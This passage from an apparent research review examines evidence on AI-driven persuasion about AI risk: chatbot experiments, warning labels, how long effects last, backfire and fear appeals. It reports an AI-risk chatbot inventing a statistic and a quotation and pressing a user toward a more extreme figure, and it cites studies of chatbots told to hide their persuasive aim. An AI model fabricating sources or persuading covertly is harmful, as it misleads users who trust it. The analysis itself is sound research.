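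*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* was also posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, and a commenter there proposed a clearly better measure. Researchers would ask about 300 paid participants to list the three most likely causes of human extinction, before and after using the chatbot, and count how many added AI or moved it up the list. Samin liked the idea. The study would still need a control group that talked to a chatbot about something else.

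A more serious criticism concerns the chatbot's accuracy. The user titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot" after asking it about expert opinion. The chatbot attributed a figure of 69% and a quotation to a real paper that contained neither, and every link in that part of the conversation was dead.

Samin replied that a note on the page warns about invented links, that questions about surveys are rare, and that most conversations are about the arguments themselves. Samin also said that the chatbot does not deliberately invent facts to help its side. Elsewhere in titotal's conversations, the chatbot said that most surveys of machine-learning researchers show much lower estimates of the risk.

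The first part of this reply is a fair defence against the charge of propaganda, since a program designed only to exaggerate expert support would probably not have mentioned those surveys. But a reader who believes a false quotation is misled even if nobody intended it, and the 2026 experiments suggest that readers rarely notice. Readers are also asked, in a note at the bottom of the page, to do the checking themselves. The makers could prevent false quotations by having the chatbot quote only from a fixed set of checked sources.

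Accurate citations wouldn't fix overconfidence. Another LessWrong user told the chatbot that humanity was probably playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded, not all six, and that this was still a very dumb idea. The chatbot kept trying to convince them that it was six. This is one anecdote, but it shows one way a persuasive program can fail someone who already agrees that the risk is unacceptable. Few of the experts in earlier surveys would have put the risk anywhere near five in six.

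### Warning people about the AI's aim

If AI can persuade people of false claims, telling them what it is trying to do might protect them, but labelling the chatbot as an AI doesn't. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Their support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

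A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more, thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, and favoured stronger penalties against it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* can't separate the effect of learning the aim from the effect of learning that the chatbot had orders to hide it.

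A much vaguer warning can work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. This warning cut the change in political attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

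Warnings don't always make people recognise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a shopping experiment in which they warned participants that a chatbot would promote some products and marked those products "Sponsored". Salvi and colleagues judged these measures insufficient. They suggest that people took the label as information about the product but didn't see the chatbot's arguments for it as a sales pitch.

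Telling conspiracy believers about the AI's aim also made little difference. Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that the dialogue kept at least half of its effect. The kind of claim may explain the difference from politics. If an AI says that a rod held up the flag on the moon, its motive hardly affects whether that explains the photograph, but if it gives ten arguments for a housing policy, learning that somebody told it to leave out the arguments against is a good reason to discount the ten it gave. The wording may matter too, since the conspiracy believers were told that the AI would try to persuade them but heard nothing about selective information.

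AI risk is like a disputed policy in that there are serious arguments on both sides, so a warning would probably weaken a dialogue about AI risk more than a dialogue about the moon landing. But the political experiments tested only one-sided persuaders, so we can't tell from them whether a warning would make people reject misleading arguments more than honest ones. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

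### Whether advocates should use it

When Samin announced the chatbot, a reader named Ian Turner asked whether the method depended on being right, or whether someone could use it in the same way to automate persuading people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that it did, because most conversations were about valid arguments. The conspiracy experiments are evidence against this, because they show that an AI can persuade people of false claims, and can still do so to some extent when it uses only accurate facts.

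Samin worried that others could rewrite the chatbot's instructions to argue for anything, so he shared them only with a few allied organisations. Commenters on LessWrong discussed this as a question about symmetric tools, which work equally well for true and false claims. One replied that a chatbot can argue honestly even if others could adapt its code to argue dishonestly, and that refusing to release anything adaptable would rule out almost every useful tool. Keeping the instructions secret achieves little, since Costello and colleagues needed only ordinary commercial models and a prompt.

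A separate objection, from one commenter, is that if both sides use persuasive chatbots, the richer side will win, and companies that oppose AI regulation have billions of dollars. AIGSI × AISGF disagrees, saying that "when both sides have a chance to present their arguments, our side wins", but there is little evidence for that claim. The side arguing that AI is an existential threat officially lost three points at the Munk debate, and months of argument between forecasters in 2023 barely changed the sceptics' views.

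Stafford, who ran the British vaccine experiment with Brand, is less worried about this prospect. *Language models are persuasive* argues that language models mainly scale up ordinary conversation, and that anyone they persuade in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other. That is plausible in an election, where both sides campaign, but less certain for AI risk, because a person may hear about it from a single chatbot and never look for the opposing case.

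An advocate who is open about their purpose is less likely to face the backlash against secret instructions, though openness may still reduce the persuasive effect. One LessWrong commenter became guarded because the site was so clearly meant to convince them, and suggested that it first ask people what they believe. Samin thought it would be misleading to profess interest in visitors' opinions when the site's aim was to inform them. An advocate may lose little by being direct, since the conversations that Argyle's team built around questions were often the least persuasive.

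Advocates also have options other than a persuasive chatbot or none. AISafety.info's chatbot, for example, relies on human-written answers and links to its sources. Samin says that it handles unusual questions less well, while one of its developers says that it has improved at them but still writes too densely for the average person. Those weaknesses may be acceptable to an advocate who wants people to be able to check what they read.

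Researchers could also test an AI risk chatbot as Costello and colleagues tested conspiracy theories, by having the same model argue to some people that the risk is high and to others that it is low, under the same rule about accuracy. One LessWrong commenter made a similar suggestion. If both versions moved people equally far, the chatbot's makers would have to stop citing changed minds as support for their conclusion. If the version arguing that the risk is high moved people much further, that would be modest evidence for that view, unless the model's training data contained better-written arguments for one side.

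## Follow-up studies of how long the change lasts

Experimenters usually measure opinions within minutes of participants reading an essay or having a conversation. For an advocate, how long the change lasts can matter more than how large it is at first, since someone who worries about AI for one afternoon is unlikely to vote or donate differently.

### Newspaper opinion pieces

The best evidence on essays comes from a US study, *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned 3,571 people to read one of five real op-eds or nothing. Each op-ed took two to four minutes to read and argued for a libertarian position, such as a flat tax or replacing veterans' government health care with vouchers. Everyone then answered questions on all five topics.

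Each op-ed changed opinions on its own topic and had little or no effect on the other four. The average effect was 0.52 standard deviations, and Coppock and colleagues reported shifts of 10 to 20 percentage points. In a second experiment, on 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals, the effects were about half as large.

Coppock and colleagues asked the first group the same questions again after 10 and 30 days, without showing anyone the op-ed again. After 10 days, 52% of the initial effect remained. After 30 days, 50% remained, although the researchers had expected the effect to keep shrinking.

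Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that paid the participants and employed the scholars who wrote four of the op-eds. The researchers also chose questions that closely matched the op-eds' arguments, which probably made the immediate effects larger. It is less clear why either would make the effects last longer. To check for demand effects, the team had half the participants read a different op-ed at the 10-day survey, which made a negligible difference.

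The op-ed experiment is one of 18 that Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, analysed together. On average, 44% of the immediate effect was left after about 10 days. Coppock expected new information to last longer than framing, which only draws attention to something people already know. The theory treats an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations:

opinion = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

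Each c is a consideration, such as the cost of a policy, and each w is the weight a person gives it. In Coppock's example, a framing message raises the weight of an existing consideration from 0.5 to 0.8. Ten days later the weight has fallen to 0.6, so a third of the change remains. An informative message adds a new consideration with a weight of 0.3, which later falls to 0.2, so two thirds of the change remains.

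The results fit this idea. Coppock predicted strong persistence for five experiments, all with informative messages, and on average 58% of their effect remained at follow-up. In the experiments for which Coppock predicted weak persistence, 18% remained. However, Coppock registered predictions in advance for only ten of the 18 experiments, and those ten included none of the five predicted to show strong persistence.

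Telling people what economists agree on changed their policy views, but only 15% of that effect was left after 10 days. If appeals to AI experts work the same way, their effect may also fade quickly.

### AI dialogues after one or two months

The most durable change in any of these studies was in belief in conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief in their theory again 10 days and two months after the dialogue. Belief had fallen by 16.8 points and did not detectably recover. The estimated change over the two months was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so at most around a seventh of the effect had faded. Even if the 14% of participants who did not return had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

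Changes in political opinion faded much more. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their 2025 experiments after a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, or about 3 or 4 points of the original 9.

Changes in views of election candidates seem to have faded by about as much, but the evidence is weaker. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans talk with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More than a month later, about a third of the change seemed to be left. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* presents this as an answer to critics who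 thought the shifts were too volatile to matter.

Lin and colleagues got the estimate of one third by calculating how much of each person's change right after the conversation remained at the follow-up, which was 34% on average. This calculation does not compare the randomly assigned groups. People's answers also vary at random, so someone whose real rating is 70 might carelessly answer 60 before the conversation, then 70 after it and 70 a month later. This looks like a ten-point change that lasted in full, although the chatbot had no effect.

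Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the chatbot had no effect, and each person's three answers were a stable opinion plus small random errors, the adjusted method would still show that nearly half of the change had lasted. The team justified the method with simulations in which people report their first opinion without error.

Comparing the assigned groups directly avoids this problem. By that measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which could be due to chance. The same comparison for voting intentions shows how noisy these figures are. Almost all of the effect on people's probability of voting for Harris remained (about 3 points both times), but almost none of the effect on voting for Trump did (2.2 points at first and 0.04 later). Lin and colleagues preferred their own method because the direct comparison needs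 many more people to detect a small remaining effect. That is true, but it supports running a larger follow-up more than it supports the estimate of one third.

Participants in a follow-up survey may also remember what the researchers wanted to hear. Walter dealt with this by disguising the survey. In an experiment on US support for Ukraine, 811 Americans talked either with a chatbot that tried to move them to a middle position or with a neutral one. About a month later, Walter invited them to what looked like an unrelated survey, which came from a different researcher account and had a new design and extra questions on other subjects. About 70% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant.

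This makes a demand effect an unlikely explanation for the lasting change. But the neutral chatbot had instructions to make people more confident in the view they already held, so its effect on them may explain some of the difference between the groups.

### Five to ten months later

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the 4,055 people who had discussed a British policy with an AI, a debater, a canvasser or a layperson, and 2,782 answered the same questions again. Half answered at least 10 months after the conversation, and the rest answered five to 10 months after it.

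Among those who returned, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which could be zero. AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

At follow-up, AI kept about 14% of its effect and humans kept 5%. The humans' confidence interval extends to 26% of their original effect, so this is poor evidence that AI's effects fade more slowly. It is better evidence against AI's effects fading faster. The elaboration likelihood model predicts faster fading if AI's long, instant replies keep people from thinking carefully, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this.

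In another experiment, an AI or a canvasser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

| Study | Format and topic | Immediate effect | Delay | Effect left | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues | Op-eds on five policies | 0.52 standard deviations | 10 days | 52% | 84% |
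| Coppock and colleagues | Op-eds on five policies | 0.52 standard deviations | 30 days | 50% | 69% |
| Costello and colleagues | AI dialogue, conspiracy theories | 16.8 points | 2 months | No detectable loss | 86% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | AI dialogue, British policies | About 9 points | 1 month | 36% to 42% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | AI dialogue, US candidates | About 2 to 4 points | Over 1 month | 26% or 34%, depending on method | 84% |
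| Walter | AI dialogue, Ukraine | 0.39 on a seven-point scale | 29 days | Still significant | 70% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI dialogue, British policies | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 14% (1.9 points) | 69% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Text chat with a human, British policies | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 5% (0.4 points) | 69% |

Nothing in the table suggests that the effects of essays fade faster than those of AI dialogues. After a month, the op-eds had kept a larger share of their effect than the AI dialogues about British policies or American candidates. But the topics and participants differed, and none of these follow-ups compared an essay with a dialogue in the same experiment.

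### What a fixed rate of decay would predict

The simplest assumption is that an effect loses the same share of its strength every month. If a fraction r survives each month, the effect after m months is:

effect after m months = immediate effect × rᵐ

Based on the 2025 follow-up, the fraction of the effect that remains after each month (r) is between 0.36 and 0.42. At that rate, an initial effect of 12.9 points should shrink to about 5 points after one month, between 0.08 and 0.17 points after five, and no more than 0.002 points after ten. The 2026 follow-up found an effect of 1.9 points, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval, 0.4 points, is more than twice the five-month prediction.

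The assumption that the effect fades at a fixed rate also fails when worked backwards from the ten-month result. To fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months at a fixed rate, the effect would have to keep about 83% of its size each month. The 2025 follow-up found only half that share left after the first month.

A fast drop followed by a slow one fits both results. If the effect shrinks by 60% in the first month and by 10% in each later month, an initial 12.9 points falls to 5.2 after one month and 2.0 after ten.

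The two follow-ups are not strictly comparable. The 2025 experiments covered 707 issues. The later ones used mostly newer models and covered ten issues, which debaters had picked as easy to argue. People could also take part in the later experiments several times, and any who discussed the same issue twice would have had a reminder.

The op-ed experiment avoids these problems because it followed one group of people over time, and it shows the same pattern. If the effect shrank at a fixed rate, a fall to 52% after 10 days would mean a fall to 14% after 30 days (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52), but half of the original effect remained. Coppock suggests that people at first give a new consideration too much weight because they have just read about it, and that they soon give it less weight but still remember it. The average effect would also follow this curve if some people reverted within days and others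 kept their new view for years.

This complicates any comparison with deep canvassing, whose effects have lasted for months. In the immigration experiment, Kalla and Broockman first measured opinions a week after the visit, so an effect that looks stable from then until the fourth month could still have lost half its strength in the first few days.

### Why some changes last longer

The effects of the conspiracy dialogues most plausibly lasted so well because of the type of belief involved. If someone believes a theory because of a particular piece of evidence, learning that the evidence is wrong removes their reason for believing it. When someone is judging a policy, a new fact is only one of many considerations, so they can accept it and still gradually return to their old view as the other considerations start to matter more to them again.

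Information alone doesn't make a change last. The AI in the 2026 experiments relied heavily on facts, yet most of its effect on people's views faded. For a change to last, the facts may need to settle the question, as they can for many conspiracy theories, or they may need to address each person's own reasons for their view. The conspiracy dialogues did both, so they cannot show which mattered.

The change may also fade because people later hear the other side. Voters who talked with a chatbot in late summer 2024 then went through the last weeks of a presidential campaign, while few people who read an op-ed about the railway company Amtrak are likely to have seen a reply to it within a month. This could explain why the op-eds' effects lasted longer than those of the election dialogues, but it is a guess, because no one varied what participants heard after the experiment.

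Forgetting the argument would have a similar result, and the follow-ups can't distinguish between the two explanations because researchers mainly asked participants for their opinions. Researchers could also ask them to recall the argument. If participants remember it well but have returned to their old view, forgetting is not the explanation.

An effect can shrink without anyone in the treated group changing back, if the control group hears the same arguments elsewhere and catches up. In that case, the essay changed people's minds a few months sooner than they would have changed anyway.

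Dropout makes all these figures less certain. Participants who leave may have cared least about the subject and kept the least of the change. If everyone who missed the 30-day op-ed survey had returned to their original opinion, the remaining effect would be about 34% instead of 50%. The same assumption lowers the estimate of Lin and colleagues from 34% to 25%, and would lower AI's remaining effect in the 2026 follow-up from 1.9 points to about 1.3.

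These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Walter found that the people who returned had responded to the original conversation about as strongly as the full group. This is reassuring, but it can't show whether the people who didn't return kept their new opinions.

### Measuring persistence for AI risk

No study of AI risk appears to have measured how long changes in belief last. The answer probably depends on which belief the argument changed. The claim that AI systems have already broken out of a test environment is factual, and people who learn it may go on believing it, as they did with the corrections to conspiracy theories. P(doom) is a judgment that combines many uncertain considerations, so a change in it will probably fade more like a change in a policy opinion. If so, an essay that raises P(doom) by 5 points would leave it about 2 points higher after a month and less than 1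 point higher after ten months.

In the simplest test, researchers would randomly assign people to read either an essay about AI risk or one about something unrelated. They would ask both groups for their P(doom) before reading, right after, a month later and six months later, using Walter's method to disguise the later surveys. They should also ask whether AI systems could escape human control, to find out whether a change in that belief lasts longer than a change in P(doom). A third group that has a dialogue with an AI would show whether conversation makes the change last longer.

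The sample has to be large enough to detect the effect that remains at follow-up, not just the initial effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference after a month, researchers would need about 880 people in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers. If 70% returned, they would have to start with about 1,260 per group.

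The control group's later answers would help explain why a gap between the groups closed. The readers' P(doom) might have fallen as the essay's effect wore off. Or the control group's P(doom) might have risen, because AI is in the news so often that people who never read the essay may encounter its arguments within months. In that case, the essay would have persuaded its readers sooner than the news would have.

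## Tests for backfire

Many advocates fear that arguing could leave them worse off than saying nothing. So far in this report, "backfire" has meant a belief moving in the opposite direction from the message. People also use the word when someone hears both sides and becomes more extreme, when an audience turns against whoever is making the argument, or when alarm about one danger draws attention away from others. Each of these can happen without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

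### The correction that seemed to backfire

The idea became famous through an experiment on the Iraq war. In the autumn of 2005, Nyhan and Reifler (2010, *When Corrections Fail*) had 130 American undergraduates read a mock news article that quoted President Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, also read that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion.

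Among conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler's explanation for the increase was that people who encounter unwelcome information think of arguments against it, and if they try hard enough, they end up with more reasons for their original belief than they had before.

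But only 33 of the students were conservatives. With about 16 in each group, a gap of 32 points is roughly five people. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version in the spring of 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. Conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, or the new wording may have mattered, but the experiments could not show which explanation was right.

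Larger studies have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people, including the polarised topics where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that backfired. According to Poynter (2016), an earlier version of their work had found backfire on one of 36 issues, again the claim about Iraqi weapons, but not when the correction was worded more simply. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments under conditions that should in theory favour a backlash, and found none. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments in which belief in false claims by Donald Trump stayed lower after a correction than before it.

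Nyhan now agrees with the critics, and in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) calls these effects "extremely rare in practice" and says journalists and researchers exaggerated the original finding, which had appeared in only two of five studies. Nyhan thinks false beliefs survive mainly because the effects of corrections fade, corrections seldom reach the people who need them, and politicians keep repeating the falsehood. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check.

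Most of these experiments concerned facts that a reliable source could settle, and no such source exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. But for most of the public, beliefs about politicians and wars are at least as close to their identities as beliefs about AI. If corrections on those subjects rarely backfire, an essay about AI risk is unlikely to backfire with a typical reader.

### Why some people always move down

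Two of the self-described experts at Harvard lowered their P(doom) after hearing Nate Soares, and 21 of the 40 people who read AI Impacts' arguments with unanswered objections lowered theirs. People rarely give exactly the same number twice, and some would have given a lower one whatever they had heard or read, so these decreases alone don't establish backfire.

Suppose an essay raises every reader's real estimate by 3 points, and each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. About 40% of readers will then give a lower number after the essay than before it, even though the essay made all of them more worried. In a control group that read about gardening and had random errors of the same size, half would give a lower number. A researcher would need to compare the two groups to see that the essay made lower second answers less common.

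If a larger share of people lower their ratings after reading the essay than in the control group, the difference is the smallest share of readers the essay could have pushed down. The true share could be larger, because the essay may also have kept some people from lowering ratings they would otherwise have lowered. For the same reason, finding no difference doesn't prove that the essay pushed nobody down.

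Unreliable questions make the problem worse. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) found a strong link between apparent backfire and inconsistent answers when people are asked the same question twice. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study of climate messages, adds that most misinformation research that found backfire measured belief with a single question. P(doom) is usually measured with a single question too. Several questions about the same belief would be more reliable, because random errors partly cancel out.

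To test whether an argument backfires with a particular group, such as engineers at AI companies, researchers have to compare members of that group who heard it with members who did not. They should name the group in advance, because someone who checks twenty groups at the usual threshold for significance should expect about one false positive.

The sample also has to be much larger than 33. Even with good measurements beforehand, detecting a backfire of 3 points would take about 400 engineers in each group.

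### When people read both sides

A balanced set of arguments does not favour one side, so it cannot backfire in the ordinary sense. It could still polarise people if supporters remember the arguments in favour and opponents remember the arguments against.

Shamon and colleagues tested this in Germany in 2017. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) describes and reanalyses the experiment. The 1,078 participants first rated six ways of generating electricity on a nine-point scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. Each then read seven arguments for and seven against one of these technologies, such as coal or onshore wind, and rated how persuasive each argument was. They then rated the technologies again.

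Participants' judgments of the arguments were clearly biased. Supporters of a technology found the arguments for it more persuasive, opponents preferred the arguments against it, and the bias was strongest among people with extreme views. Yet the original study found no overall polarisation. Some people became more extreme and others more moderate, and these changes could cancel out. Biased ratings are therefore poor evidence that an argument has made anyone more extreme, and high ratings are similarly poor evidence of persuasion.

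Banisch and Shamon built a model to explain how both can happen. In the model, a person can hold up to four arguments for a technology and four against, and their attitude, *o*, is the number for minus the number against, from −4 to +4. A supporter already holds most of the arguments in favour, so most of what they could still learn comes from the other side, which pulls them towards the middle. But they are also more likely to accept arguments that fit their view, and a number called β measures how strong this bias is. After someone reads a balanced set, the expected change in their attitude is:

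expected change = 2 tanh(β*o* ÷ 2) − *o* ÷ 2

The first term is the effect of the bias, and the second is the pull towards the middle. (The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1.) The results for a moderate supporter at +2 are as follows.

| Strength of bias (β) | Expected change for a supporter at +2 |
|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | −1.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | +0.33 |

Balanced arguments bring everyone closer to the middle if β is below 0.5, but people near the middle drift away from it if β is above 0.5. When Banisch and Shamon fitted the model to the German data, the best value for all the technologies together was about 0.5. The values for gas and biomass were below 0.5, and those for coal, solar and both kinds of wind power were slightly above it.

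Just above the tipping point, the predicted polarisation is tiny. At a β of 0.55, a mild supporter at +1 would rise by only 0.04 points, and a strong supporter at +4 would still fall by 0.4. The model counts every change between the two ratings as an effect of the arguments, but some of the movement towards the middle may be regression to the mean. Participants rated all six technologies twice but read about only one, so researchers could use the other five as a comparison.

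Banisch and Shamon speculate that people showed less bias about gas and biomass because public debate about these energy sources was newer. If they are right, most people should for now process arguments about AI risk, where public debate is also new, with relatively little bias, and balanced material should moderate their views more than it polarises them. Walter's list of arguments for and against immigration moved readers towards the middle even though that debate is old and bitter. The sceptical and concerned forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 did not become more extreme either, though they hardly converged.

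Individual moderation may not last if people then discuss the subject. In Banisch and Shamon's simulated groups, members repeatedly passed arguments to one another, and even a weak bias led whole groups to agree on an extreme position. A strong bias split them into two hostile camps for a long time. These results come from simulations, but they suggest that a test based on a single reading session could miss some polarisation.

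### A chatbot on the wrong side

One chatbot experiment seems to be evidence against the view that backfire is rare. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for a lower budget, one argued for a higher budget, and one stayed neutral. Participants gave their preferred spending on an eight-point scale before and after.

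Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives "resisted" the chatbot that argued for cuts and that over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases. They conclude that a chatbot arguing from values a person doesn't share may reliably backfire. Their study also included a neutral chatbot, and a comparison with it points to a different conclusion.

| Participants | Moved away from the chatbot's position | Moved in the same direction after the neutral chatbot |
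|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, chatbot for lower spending | 12 of 35 raised their preference (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals, chatbot for higher spending | 7 of 62 lowered their preference (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

The difference among conservatives amounts to three people and could easily be due to chance. Liberals showed no sign of backfire: 23 of the 62 who talked with the chatbot that argued for more spending raised their preferred amount, compared with 9 of the 68 who talked with the neutral one.

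Wise and colleagues based the figure of "over half" on a reading of the conversations, counting 32 of the 62 liberals as cases of backfire. That is also the number whose preferred spending did not change. Many of them had argued passionately with the chatbot. Keeping the same position is resistance, which may be a problem for a campaigner, but backfire requires a move in the opposite direction.

The experiment also did not isolate the effect of values. The instructions told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism, one by stressing lower deficits and the other by supporting essential spending, but the chatbots argued for different conclusions. To test whether unfamiliar values cause backfire, researchers would have to keep the conclusion the same and vary the values used to argue for it. For example, they could give some conservatives a patriotic case for AI safety rules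 and others a case based on global equality.

The study could have missed a real backfire because its results exclude anyone who was annoyed enough to leave early. Of the 514 people who signed up, 178 dropped out or did not meet the requirements, which included exchanging at least six messages. The study is a reason to run a larger test, but it is only very weak evidence that mismatched values push people away.

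### Anger at the messenger

Some participants disliked the chatbot. Eight of the 60 conservative men were confrontational, mainly with the neutral chatbot and the one that argued for cuts. One of them swore at the chatbot three times, then again after it calmly repeated its case for moving money from the military to education.

Disliking the source of an argument doesn't necessarily change what a person believes about the subject. The British participants who saw a chatbot's instructions to hide its aim thought worse of the campaign behind it but still moved towards the campaign's policy. Similarly, Nyhan writes that people can accept a factual correction and still express distrust of its source.

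Nyhan and Reifler had considered whether distrust of the media explained their original result. They pointed out that a conservative who distrusted the media would have ignored the correction, not become more confident in the claim it corrected. In 2006 they attributed the same articles to either the New York Times or Fox News, and the source made no detectable difference to how well the corrections worked.

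Someone who accepts a point about AI but finds the speaker manipulative may later avoid the speaker's next article or refuse to join a campaign. Researchers would miss this if they asked only about AI risk. They could also ask whether participants would listen to the same person again, or offer them a second conversation and count how many accept.

### Whether talk of extinction frightens people away

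Trippenbach and colleagues believe that messages about extinction repel most people. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview. They suggest that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction risk, and that a stark title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may attract attention but then cause people to dismiss the message.

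Nyhan and Reifler also tested whether thinking about death affects how people respond to a correction. In their 2005 experiment, they asked some students to write about their own death before reading the article and others to write about watching television. Thinking about death did not detectably increase belief that Iraq had the weapons or make the correction less effective. The sample was small, so a modest effect is still possible.

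In the meta-analyses of frightening messages that O'Keefe and Hoeken collected, strong threats were somewhat more persuasive than weak ones on average, which is evidence against the idea that fear generally drives people away. But the results varied so much that the milder message would be more persuasive in roughly one out of three new comparisons. Even then, the frightening message might still persuade people, only less well.

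The experiments on AI had similar results. Johanna's most frightening article raised perceived risk more than the hopeful one did, and it increased support for a pause the most. On average, its readers did not defensively reject the idea.

Trippenbach and colleagues also observe that few people search online for "AI extinction", whereas news in August 2025 about chatbots and suicide led to many more searches about AI regulation. These searches show which stories made people curious, but they don't show that warnings of extinction put off those who heard them. The same paper cites polls in which about 60% of the public worried about losing control of AI, which suggests that the public can engage with the subject.

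Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a historical counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that mobilised the public. They argue that nuclear war was less abstract than an AI takeover because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If so, warnings about AI are hard to take seriously more because the threat is unfamiliar than because it involves death, and this should become easier as real incidents accumulate.

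All these experiments could miss one form of avoidance, because survey participants have to read a frightening text that people on a news site can scroll past. Fear could therefore make an article more persuasive to its readers while reducing how many people read it. A publisher could test this by showing each visitor one of two headlines at random, recording who opens the article, and later surveying everyone who saw either headline.

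### Attention to AI's present harms

Some critics accept that warnings of extinction persuade people and object for that reason. They fear that the public will worry about a speculative catastrophe and neglect biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions on one topic (existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI), and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups.

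The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Compared with the group that read nothing, those ratings changed as follows:

| Rating of AI's present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
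|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses, only the rise in Study 1 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and is the best evidence for distraction. But people in the same study rated present harms as more likely, and the fall did not recur in the larger Study 3. In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

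A rating scale may miss a backfire, though, because a person can give two problems high scores but still has to choose which one to spend an evening or a donation on. A better test would ask participants to divide money between a charity that works on present harms from AI, one that works on catastrophic risks, and a third option outside AI. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

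The effect on governments and funders may be different. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for this kind of claim, because attention to AI's immediate problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of extinction.

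That trend counts against a strong version of the distraction argument, but we can't observe how attention to present harms would have changed without the talk of extinction. It might have grown even faster, or it might have grown more slowly if warnings about extinction first got some politicians interested in AI.

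## Field evidence on reach and action

Researchers paid most of the people in these experiments to read or talk, but outside an experiment most people choose to do something else. An essay's total effect is the number of people who read it multiplied by how much it changes each reader's views on average. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of readers varies far more than the effect on each one. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

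### An assistant with a hidden aim

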